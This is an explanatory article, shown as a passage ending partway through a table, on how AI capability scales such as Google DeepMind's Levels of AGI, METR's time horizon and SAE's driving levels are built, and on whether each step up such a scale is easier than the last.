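# Scales for grading AI capability, and whether each step is easier than the last

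## What a capability scale measures and what "easier" can mean

A capability scale ranks AI systems by what they can do, using a series of levels or a running score. Most scales lead towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence (ASI), meaning one that is far better than the best humans at virtually all of them. Google DeepMind grades systems by the percentile of skilled adults they match. OpenAI has described five stages, and the research group METR measures how long a task a system can complete. Other researchers borrow psychologists' tests of human ability, and some forecasters lay out milestones from automated programming to superintelligence. Whether each step is easier than the last depends on how AI progresses, how the scale was built, and what "easier" means.

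### Why people grade

Instead of grading capability, one can ask whether AGI has arrived, but people with the same evidence give different answers. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds under a definition based on task performance. It fails under definitions based on a psychological test profile, a ladder of capabilities, or how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Under an economic definition, it can't be judged without data on whether AI replaces labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, from sources of 2024 and 2025, and concedes that independent scoring is still needed, so the individual verdicts carry little weight. Still, if two definitions measure different things, more evidence about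 what systems can do will not make them agree.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's levels, proposed grading progress toward AGI and not only its endpoint. It modeled its levels on those engineers use for self-driving cars, which let regulators and manufacturers discuss a half-automated car without first agreeing on what full automation is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from a later Google DeepMind group, added that without agreed measures people both underestimate and overhype the tools they already have. People who use a scale may still disagree about AGI, but the disagreement moves into how the scale is built, where a reader can at least find it.

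### The choices inside a scale

Someone has to choose which tasks a capability scale covers. Morris and colleagues objected to an older definition of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, because it leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Their own scale also leaves the list of tasks open because, they argued, nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do.

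In practice, researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks saturate over time, meaning that systems come to score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, could not rely on a single benchmark because benchmarks saturated and dropped out of use during the period it covers, and none had scores for every model.

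A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks as the AI system, and researchers choose very different groups. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Except at their lowest levels, Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose the widest group, the population of the whole world, in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026).

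A system that drafts contracts better than 40% of lawyers would rank below the middle among lawyers but near the top among the world's population, so its rank depends on the group it is compared with.

Romero and colleagues give examples of this confusion. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, they put experts in the field at about 70% and leading models at 85–88%, while in one evaluation of AI agents that they cite, the best systems reached only 50–70% of human performance. A journalist could write "beats experts" from one result and "far below humans" from the other. They also object that the humans in such comparisons are often whoever was easiest to recruit, such as graduate students or paid online workers. The weakness in their own remedy is that no one has tested the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that took the tests. The errors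 were low where they could check the method against known subgroups, but the world figure is still an estimate.

A scale must also specify how often a system has to succeed at a given task and what share of the tasks it has to master. Morris and colleagues don't set that share, but they expect it to be very high yet short of 100%, since individual people are inconsistent too and still count as generally intelligent. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. That rate is usually 50%, and a stricter one would give a shorter horizon for the same system. Working conditions matter too. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit this is awkward because the intelligence people credit to a model then depends on the software around it, much as if picking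 up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

These choices matter more because AI systems have uneven profiles, performing strongly on some abilities and weakly on others. *A Definition of AGI* found the models of its time proficient at tasks that draw on knowledge but critically weak at storing long-term memories. Reducing such a profile to one number requires deciding how to combine the scores. A hypothetical system might outperform 90% of people on eight abilities and 10% of people on two others. Its average percentile would be 74, its lowest would be 10, and it would beat the median person on 80% of the abilities. Each of these is a defensible summary, but they would put the system at quite different levels.

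Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when one system beats another on some tasks and loses on others, there might be no single ranking from worse to better. Comparing them would then require several scales or a partial ordering.

The remaining choice is where to draw the lines between levels, which strongly affects whether each step is easier than the last. To see why, it helps to distinguish the order of the levels from the distance between them.

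### Order and distance

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by what their numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives the order of its levels but not the distances between them. His standard example was the hardness of minerals, which geologists grade from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond according to which mineral scratches which. Corundum is graded 9, but the grades don't show how much harder diamond is. According to the Open University's *Hardness*, diamond is about four times harder than corundum in tests that press a probe into the crystal, and more than a hundred times harder in tests that measure how much material a scratch removes.

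On an interval scale, equal differences in score represent equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the rise from 20 to 30. Ratios between scores are meaningless because the zero point is set by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30.

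An ordinal scale gives only the order of its levels, so five levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 could be renumbered 1, 2, 3, 50 and 51 without losing information. The labels alone therefore cannot show that the step from the third level to the fourth is harder than the step before it. Dates don't settle this either, because an ordinal scale doesn't define how wide each step is. If systems took two years to cross one step and one year to cross the next, progress may have sped up, or the second step may have been half as wide.

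Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they were attempts to approximate interval scales. He also warned that interpolating between percentiles assumes an even spacing that an ordinal scale does not provide. This also applies to any AI scale built on percentiles of human performance. Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, and Stevens granted that this often led to fruitful results, asking only for caution about the conclusions.

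Perrier applies the same sorting to AI. A leaderboard is ordinal: it shows that one model is better than another but not by how much. A statistically fitted ability score could be an interval scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how such a fit works. It supposes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks spread in difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and near 100%. With scores for many models on many benchmarks, one can estimate all the Cs and Ds on a single numerical scale, which carries on when one benchmark saturates and a harder one replaces it.

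The curve also shows why raw scores mislead. If α is 1 and a hypothetical model's capability rises by one unit a year, starting three units below the benchmark's difficulty, its score goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gains are about 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. Progress seems to speed up and then slow down, though capability grows at a constant rate.

The equal spacing of fitted scores comes from the assumed curve, and a differently shaped curve would stretch some intervals and shrink others. *The Price of Intelligence* fits a related model and describes its origin and unit as arbitrary, which is harmless, as it is for Celsius. The error in the estimates, however, varies widely across models. A perfect score would also imply unlimited capability, so the fit moves scores of exactly 0 or 100% inward by a tenth of a percentage point. Even a perfect fit would establish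 only that equal steps in C make equal differences to the odds of success on tests, not that they take developers equal effort.

Romero and colleagues space their levels regularly in a different way, grading each question by how few people can answer it. With a base of ten, at least one person in ten can answer questions in the lowest band, between one in ten and one in a hundred can answer those in the next, and so on by factors of ten. The rule is clear, but its steps are equal only relative to how ability is spread among humans. For a machine, the move from one-in-ten questions to one-in-a-hundred questions might be laborious and the following move trivial.

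### Three senses of "easier"

People who say that the next step will be easier may mean that it will take less calendar time. They may mean that it will take less compute (the processing used to build and run AI systems), money or research effort. Or they may mean that it calls for fewer new abilities, so that a system can get there by doing what it already does more reliably. A step may well be easier in one of these senses but not in another.

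Suppose a company spends $100 million a year and takes 24 months to move its systems up one level, for a total of $200 million. It then raises its budget to $1 billion a year and completes the next step in 12 months, for a total of $1 billion. The second step took half the time but five times the money. If total spending were all that mattered, the step would have taken ten years on the old budget. Someone who sees only the release dates would conclude that the steps are getting easier, while someone who sees the spending would conclude that they are getting harder. Both are right about what they measure, but the spending is more relevant to what comes next, because the quick pace lasts only as long as the company can keep raising its budget.

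The new abilities a step requires are harder to count. A step may require none, or it may require one the system lacks, such as remembering what it learned three weeks ago. In that case, further gains in mathematics or general knowledge will not get the system to the next level. Such delays are more likely when a system's abilities are uneven. Gaining an ability may also speed up later progress. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a system can learn new skills, progress to the next level may accelerate, but they offer no measurement of this.

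The count also depends on the list of abilities used. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into 10 faculties, while Romero and colleagues calibrate 18 dimensions of capability and knowledge. A step that requires one new ability on one list could require three on another, so anyone claiming that a step needs fewer new abilities has to specify the list.

### An invented example: where the lines fall

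Even if "easier" just means taking less calendar time, the choice of levels can create an artificial pattern. For example, the length of task a system can complete, its task length, might double every 6 months without fail. Someone might set levels at 1 hour, 8 hours, 40 hours, 167 hours and 2,000 hours, which are natural choices because they correspond to an hour and a working day, week, month and year. The number of doublings in each step is the base-2 logarithm of the higher level divided by the lower one.

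| Step | Ratio | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour to 8 hours | 8 | 3.0 | 18 |
| 8 to 40 hours | 5 | 2.3 | 14 |
| 40 to 167 hours | 4.2 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 167 to 2,000 hours | 12 | 3.6 | 21 |

The second and third steps each take less time than the one before, so they seem easier, and then the last step seems much harder. The system's rate of progress stays the same throughout. The pattern comes from the working calendar, which has five days in a week, a little over four weeks in a month and twelve months in a year.

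Setting the levels at different points would change how the same system's progress looks. With levels at 1, 16, 128, 512 and 1,024 hours, the steps take 24, 18, 12 and 6 months, which looks like runaway acceleration. With levels at 1, 2, 8, 64 and 1,024 hours, they take 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, and progress appears to slow. With levels at 1, 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 hours, every step takes 18 months.

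Counting hours of task length instead of levels gives yet another answer. With the original level boundaries, the system gains 7 hours over the first step, less than half an hour per month, and 1,833 hours over the last, about 85 per month. The last step, which had looked like a barrier, is now by far the fastest. Hours measure a task's duration in equal intervals, but whether each extra hour or each extra doubling is an equal gain in capability is a further assumption, which measuring duration cannot test. If doublings are the right unit, progress in calendar time speeds up only when the doubling time gets shorter, wherever the levels are drawn.

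## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's scale defines its levels by percentiles of human skill. One level begins at the median skilled adult, and the higher levels begin at the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile and performance better than everyone's. Morris and colleagues released the first version in 2023 and a revision in September 2025. Later papers from the company still use its labels when defining AGI.

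### Six principles

Morris and colleagues started from nine existing definitions of AGI and examined what each got right or missed. They set aside the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its writing from a person's, because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. They thought the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work, might leave out artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could do such a range of things. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code but doesn't reliably get it right isn't good enough yet, however broad its abilities are.

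"Levels of AGI" proposes six principles for defining AGI. The definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. It should require both breadth and depth of ability. It should leave out physical tasks but include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system should qualify as AGI once it has demonstrated the required abilities, even if law or custom prevents its use. The tests should resemble tasks that people value, including those that are hard to score. Finally, the definition should include stages on the way to AGI as well as the endpoint.

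The principle about demonstrations is in tension with the one about realistic tasks. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, their third level, because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. But most users can't write the prompts that bring out its best work, so in practice it may perform only at the level below. Although the published scale uses the higher rating, Morris and colleagues also want benchmarks that reflect ordinary use, which would produce the lower one.

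### The grid

The scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Together they form a grid, with one column for narrow systems and one for general systems.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
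| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none yet |
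| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | none yet |

The fourth level was called "Virtuoso" until the 2025 revision, which took the new name from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). A general system at the fifth level is by definition a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues suggest that such a system might also do things no human can, such as communicating with animals, so the fifth level has no upper limit.

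The comparison group changes partway up the scale, because only the levels above Emerging compare a system with adults who have the skill. A system that translates Finnish slightly better than someone who speaks no Finnish would count as Emerging, but to become Competent it would have to match the median person who can translate Finnish. The scale doesn't measure how far apart those two points are.

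Rival definitions of AGI also fit on the grid. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging and OpenAI's at Exceptional. They think Competent fits most of the others, including one that Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and co-author of the paper, helped popularize. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore be using thresholds three levels apart.

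Autonomy has a separate scale because a capable system need not act alone. The scale has six levels, starting with no AI and followed by AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, and a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" these levels but does not determine which one is used. They expect an Emerging AGI to serve well as a consultant, for instance by summarizing documents on request, and full autonomy to suit only an Exceptional AGI or a superintelligence. A developer or user can choose less autonomy than the system could handle. For example, someone learning to drive might drive a car that could drive itself.

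### Placing a system

To rate a system, an evaluator would choose a set of cognitive tasks and, for each one, test a sample of adults who have the skill. The percentile of the system's score among theirs determines its level on that task. Its overall rating is the highest level it reaches on most of the tasks.

Morris and colleagues applied these steps informally to the chatbots of September 2023. They rated the chatbots Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so the overall rating was Emerging. They also recommended that developers publish each model's full mix of levels across tasks. One reason is safety. A system that became expert in chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous, and a single overall rating would hide that.

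"Levels of AGI" does not supply a benchmark. It leaves open which tasks to include, whether some of them, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory, and whether the people AI is compared with may use tools, including AI tools. It calls for a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks.

"Levels of AGI" does not fix the share of tasks on which a system must meet a level's standard, and the choice can change the system's rating. The paper defines a level by performance on "most" tasks, while its discussion of testing refers to a "majority" in one place and a very high percentage in another. Suppose a system is tested on 20 tasks. It reaches at least the 99th percentile on 4, falls between the 90th and 99th on 7 and between the 50th and 90th on 5, and stays below the median on 4. It therefore meets the Expert standard on 11 tasks (55%) and the Competent standard on 16 (80%).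 The system is an Expert AGI if a level requires a bare majority of tasks, Competent if it requires 75%, and still Emerging if it requires 90%.

Aguilera Briones similarly argues that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. There is also no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and both remain tied to the company that wrote the scale. Aguilera Briones treats this as a matter of governance, not as evidence that Google DeepMind had a strategic motive for its "Emerging" rating. Still, the scale has no pass mark, which leaves a company a lot of room for judgment when it grades its own products.

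### Where systems stand

The 2025 revision kept the ratings from 2023, and more recent placements by people at Google DeepMind are consistent with them. In a podcast interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg called current systems uneven. He said they could speak about 150 languages, which no person can, but were poor at learning new skills over an extended period. They also had trouble reasoning about pictures, such as counting the lines that meet at one point in a diagram or working out that a car looks smaller only because it is further away.

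Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that AGI had not arrived, and listed weak long-term planning and the lack of continual learning among the obstacles (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) equates AGI with the Competent level and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, which implies that the systems of 2026 are at the Emerging level.

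If so, the overall rating has not changed in three years, even though one skill, mathematics, has gone up several levels. Morris and colleagues rated mathematics as Emerging in 2023. In 2025 a Google DeepMind model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that have since produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. A scale on which ChatGPT in 2023 and the best systems of 2026 get the same grade is not much use for tracking yearly progress.

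The grade is also uncertain, because these placements rest on informed judgment rather than on percentiles measured across an agreed set of tasks. Burnell and colleagues, who call the levels a first step, set out to fill that gap. Someone who took "most tasks" to mean a bare majority could argue that current systems are already Competent. *Levels of AGI* seems to set a much stricter pass mark, under which a few persistent weaknesses are enough to keep a system at a lower level.

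### How far apart the levels are

Percentiles rank skill levels but don't measure the distances between them, so any claim about the size of the steps needs an assumption about how skill is distributed. The most familiar assumption is a normal distribution, or bell curve, which allows distances to be measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The 50th percentile is then at 0, the 90th at 1.28 and the 99th at 2.33. The position of "better than all humans" depends on how many humans there are, but the best of a million people would typically be about 4.8 standard deviations above the median. The last column below is for a hypothetical system that improves by exactly one standard deviation a year.

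| Step | Distance in standard deviations | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Competent to Expert | 1.28 | 15 |
| Expert to Exceptional | 1.05 | 13 |
| Exceptional to Superhuman | 2.5 | 30 |

The step to Exceptional looks slightly easier than the one before it, and the step to Superhuman looks more than twice as hard. As in the task-length example, this pattern comes entirely from where the thresholds are set, which here are the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles and the best person alive. The step from Emerging to Competent has no figure because Emerging has no percentile.

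The last step, from Exceptional to Superhuman, takes longer when more people have the skill. If only a thousand people have it, the best of them would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the step would take 10 months, making it the easiest of the three. If five billion people have it, the best would be at about 6.3, and the step would take four years. So even on the most favorable assumption about how human ability is distributed, the last step is hard for common skills and easy for rare ones.

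The assumption that human skill follows a bell curve may well be wrong in the unit that matters. If each standard deviation of skill doubled a person's useful output, the median person would produce 1 unit, the person at the 90th percentile 2.4, the one at the 99th 5 and the best of a million about 28. The steps between them would be 1.4, 2.6 and 23 units, each larger than the last, even though everyone's percentile would be unchanged.

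On some tasks, almost everyone performs equally well. Nearly every adult can count the lines meeting at a point in a simple diagram, so the median person and the person at the 99th percentile both get full marks. A system that reaches Competent on such a task also reaches Expert and Exceptional without further improvement. It can never reach Superhuman, because it can only tie with the people who make no mistakes. Several of the weaknesses that Legg described are on tasks of this kind.

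A deeper problem is that the bell curve describes how people differ from one another, and a gap that is hard for people to close need not be hard for a machine. According to Legg, some weaknesses, such as reasoning about pictures, mainly require more data of the right kind. Others, such as continual learning, require changes to the design, which might include a separate store for new memories and a way of training them back into the model. A system might go from the 50th percentile to the 99th on one skill with a better dataset, but remain below the 50th on another until someone invents a missing component.

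Current systems are uneven, which gives some support to the idea that later steps will be easier. Suppose the pass mark is 18 tasks out of 20, and a system reaches the 99th percentile on 16 of them but falls below the median on the other 4. It has to bring two of the weak tasks up to the median to become Competent. It then only has to keep improving at those two to become Expert and then Exceptional, because it is already at the 99th percentile on the other 16 it needs. Genewein and colleagues expect something like this, as they say the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks.

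The conclusion reverses for a system with a less lopsided profile. Under the same pass mark of 18, the system in the earlier 20-task example would have to improve from its present scores on 2 tasks to become Competent, 7 to become Expert and 14 to become Exceptional. Whether the higher levels follow quickly therefore depends on how polarized a system's skills are when it reaches the Competent level, and on whether the last skills to reach that level keep improving. If developers published a system's mixture of levels, as Morris and colleagues asked, it would help to show how polarized its skills are.

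### Learning to learn

Morris and colleagues say little about whether each level is easier to reach than the last. They note only that progress between levels may be nonlinear and that the ability to learn new skills may speed it up. The second idea is plausible because developers now have to collect data and retrain a model to give it most new skills, whereas a system that could learn on the job might pick up the skills it lacked by itself.

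The ability to learn would speed up a whole step only if most of what separates the system from the next level were skills that practice can teach. Suppose the next level requires 100 further skills and developers can add 20 a year, so the step takes five years. A system that taught itself 60 a year would finish in 20 months. But if 20 of the 100 skills depended on new designs, which developers could supply at only five a year, the step would take four years however quickly the system learned the other 80, and the ability to learn would save one year instead of more than three.

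The system would also have to retain its new skills without damaging what it already knew. Machines may have an advantage here, since one copy of a system can pass on what it has learned to all the others, while people have to start again with each student. Practice would also have to keep working near the top of the scale. A learner on the way to the 50th percentile has plenty of better performers to imitate, but one beyond the 99th has few and, for many tasks, few people who can judge its attempts. Attempts are much easier to judge in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof, than in running a company, where the results take years to come in and depend on many other things.

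As of early 2026, the argument's first premise was not yet true. Hassabis described models as "kind of frozen" once their developers release them, and Legg said much the same. On this scale, learning new skills is one of the tasks that a general system should be able to do. If that task is compulsory, a system must be able to learn new skills before it can be rated Competent. The hard part would then fall within the step from Emerging to Competent, and most of the benefit would appear in later steps. The argument would therefore predict a long wait at Emerging, but a long wait would be equally likely if progress were simply slow, so the wait so far is not evidence for either view.

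### Legg's shorter scale

In the 2025 interview, Legg used a simpler scale with three stages. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human cognition can achieve, including inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Superintelligence goes far beyond that, though Legg said every definition of it he had tried to write had a significant problem.

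Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI is clearer than anything in the levels paper. A system would first attempt perhaps thousands of tasks on which testers know how people typically perform, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team with access to its inner workings would spend a month or more looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If they found none, Legg would say that minimal AGI had arrived for most practical purposes. The test sets the pass mark at 100%, which is stricter than the "probably not 100%" in the levels paper, which he co-wrote. The result would also depend on how long and how cleverly the team looked.

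Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, a forecast he says he put on his blog in 2009. That date has stayed the same for sixteen years, which could reflect either a good model of progress or a reluctance to revise. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He did not explain how he arrived at that gap, but he said that building a system with typical human abilities doesn't mean knowing "all the recipes and algorithms" behind extraordinary ones, which suggests he thinks the second step may require something new.

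On the levels scale, his step from minimal to full AGI runs from Competent to somewhere around the top of Exceptional. In the bell-curve example, that is the range from the median person to the best of a million. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, five years after Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the day as Emerging, then on his forecast this step would take about as long as the one from Emerging to Competent, and perhaps less. That would count as getting easier in calendar time. However, this is one person's forecast, and it leaves out how much more money and computing power the later step might require.

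Legg doesn't expect progress to stop at the human range. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at about 30 meters per second, while a data center can draw 200 megawatts and send signals at the speed of light. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that the best human marks a natural limit. It doesn't show how long a system would take to reach or pass that level, since nobody knows how much capability the extra power would add.

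Legg's dates fit those of his colleague Hassabis better given their different definitions of AGI. In February 2026 Hassabis put AGI five to eight years away, between 2031 and 2034, which is several years later than Legg's 2028. But Hassabis associates AGI with "true creativity", including the ability to come up with the right scientific questions, which is much closer to Legg's full AGI. Full AGI three to six years after 2028 would also arrive between 2031 and 2034.

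## How the steps were spaced in board games, image recognition and driving

Legg and Hassabis forecast steps that no general system has yet taken. But on a few single tasks, machines have already gone from beginner to better than any human, and the records are long enough to measure how long each step took. Most of those tasks are board games. Driving is less clear-cut. It has its own scale, and its milestones have repeatedly arrived later than predicted.

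### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, worked out when machines passed human beginners on several tasks and when they passed the best humans. These two dates divide each task's history into periods when machines were below, within and above the human range.

| Task | Below | Within | Above, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | 49 years (1957–2006) | 14 years |
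| English draughts | 4 to 10 years (from 1951) | 33 to 38 years (to 1994) | 13 years (ended 2007) |
| Go | up to 19 years (from 1968) | over 30 years (to 2017) | 3 years |
| ImageNet picture sorting | over 14 years (from 1998) | 3 years (2012–2015) | 5 years |

The middle column starts at beginner level, so it covers a wider range of skill than the steps from Competent to Superhuman on Google DeepMind's scale, which start at the median skilled adult.

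Chess has the best records because players have ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 above an opponent should score about ten times as many points, and equal rating gaps represent equal changes in the odds. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Katja Grace puts beginners at about 800 and the highest human rating at 2882. The first complete chess program, from 1957, played at about 800. Grace dates the end of the human range to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902, rather than to Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558.

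The early figures are uncertain. The 1957 rating comes from a chart that seems to cite no source, and another chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. Errors of that size could move the start by several years, but they wouldn't reduce half a century to a year or two.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives a rating from the middle of the range, 1631, for the top program in 1984 on a Swedish list of personal-computer programs. On these figures, machines gained about 31 points a year before 1984, 58 a year from then until 2006, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, so the upper part of the human range looks easier than the lower part. However, larger machines in 1984 may well have played better than home computers, in which case some of the speed-up isn't real.

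Chess programs also benefited from faster computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of progress in computer chess to computing power and the rest to better algorithms, although the estimate rests on versions of a single program, Stockfish. Ratings climbed fairly steadily over these decades while computing power grew exponentially, so the later steps took no longer than the earlier ones but used far more computation.

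Progress in Go was less even. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, counts more than 30 years from beginner to superhuman, but the last part went very fast. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recalls that in 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. By September 2015, no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Someone who started timing in 2015 would have concluded that machines cross the professional range in months. Grace notes that the top ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones, which may partly explain the speed.

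Draughts is the only game here in which progress above the human range has, in a sense, finished. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) recounts that the program Chinook took the title in 1994 after six draws with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. In 2007 a Canadian team worked out how to play from the opening position without ever losing. A program could still get better at beating weak opponents, but no human or machine could beat one that played the 2007 solution.

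Image recognition breaks the pattern, since software crossed the human range in only three years. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and the usual test allows five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner's mark at 81%, the median score of five people (the researchers and a few friends). It set the expert's mark at about 95%, the score of the better of two annotators who had practiced on the categories. Software passed the beginner's mark in 2012 and the expert's in 2015.

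Neither mark is much like a chess champion's rating. Chess champions are the most gifted of millions of players and have studied for a lifetime, but nobody spends a childhood learning to sort ImageNet photographs, so the distance from novice to best known human was short. The second crossing is also open to dispute. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, cites a later study that accepted several correct labels for a picture and scored living things separately from objects. Under that scoring, the median human got 99% and the best model 95%. So the three-year figure may reflect a low bar for "expert" more than fast progress. In StarCraft, a video game with professional players, AI Impacts found that machines took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level.

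### Yudkowsky's narrow band

These durations are relevant to a well-known argument that AI will pass through the human range almost at once. In a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near its left end. He put the two humans very close together because, he argued, their brains have all the same parts and differ by "engine tweaks" at most, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more. He said people miss this because they deal only with other people. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be far to the right.

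Yudkowsky's essay is about the distance between brain designs and gives no timetable. Slate Star Codex describes one that could follow from it, in which an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might reach the level of the average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein's level on January 2.

Board game programs took decades to pass through the human range. Chess programs spent 49 of their first 63 years inside it, draughts programs at least 33 of 56, and Go programs at least 30 of 52. Measured in rating points instead of years, the human range still takes up about three-quarters of the distance between the chess program of 1957 and the best one of 2020. Only image recognition, where programs spent 3 of 22 years in the human range, looks like Yudkowsky's line, on which that range is a small part of the scale.

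His claim about brains could still be correct, but similar designs don't imply that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects that inference outright. Its companion piece, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, explains that a small change can easily make a machine worse, regardless of how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not intelligence was hard to build. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a living person's, yet nobody would conclude that an AI matching the first nearly matches the second.

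The same reasoning counts against Hofstadter's side. If human variation is a poor guide to how hard intelligence is to build, then a wide gap between ordinary people and Einstein is not evidence that AI would cross it slowly. The remaining evidence is the timed histories, and there are reasons to doubt that board games are a fair sample of them. Slate Star Codex points out that mice don't play chess, and that the worst human players may be about as bad as it is possible to be. Human brains did not evolve for chess, and most people use their brains very inefficiently when they play it. If so, a program that only follows the rules is already in the human range, and there can be no long period of progress below that range.

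On this account, for tasks that brains did evolve for, such as seeing, machines should spend a long time below the human range and then cross it quickly. The ImageNet dates fit this pattern, but driving doesn't, even though it draws on much the same abilities. According to a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. One explanation in the post is that the cars' abilities were uneven. They had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but they handled icy roads and stray animals worse, so their average performance was somewhere in the human range.

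The histories are therefore strong evidence against programs built for a single game crossing the human range in days or months. They are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, as AI Impacts concedes. Practice makes an enormous difference in chess but may matter less to general ability, which would make the human range narrower for general ability than for chess.

### What the driving levels measure

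Morris and colleagues modeled their levels on a scale for automated driving from SAE International, an association of engineers. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels by which parts of the driving the machine does.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Backup when something fails | Conditions |
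|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | driver | driver | driver | – |
| 1: Driver assistance | shared | driver | driver | limited |
| 2: Partial | system | driver | driver | limited |
| 3: Conditional | system | system | a person on standby | limited |
| 4: High | system | system | system | limited |
| 5: Full | system | system | system | wherever a person could drive |

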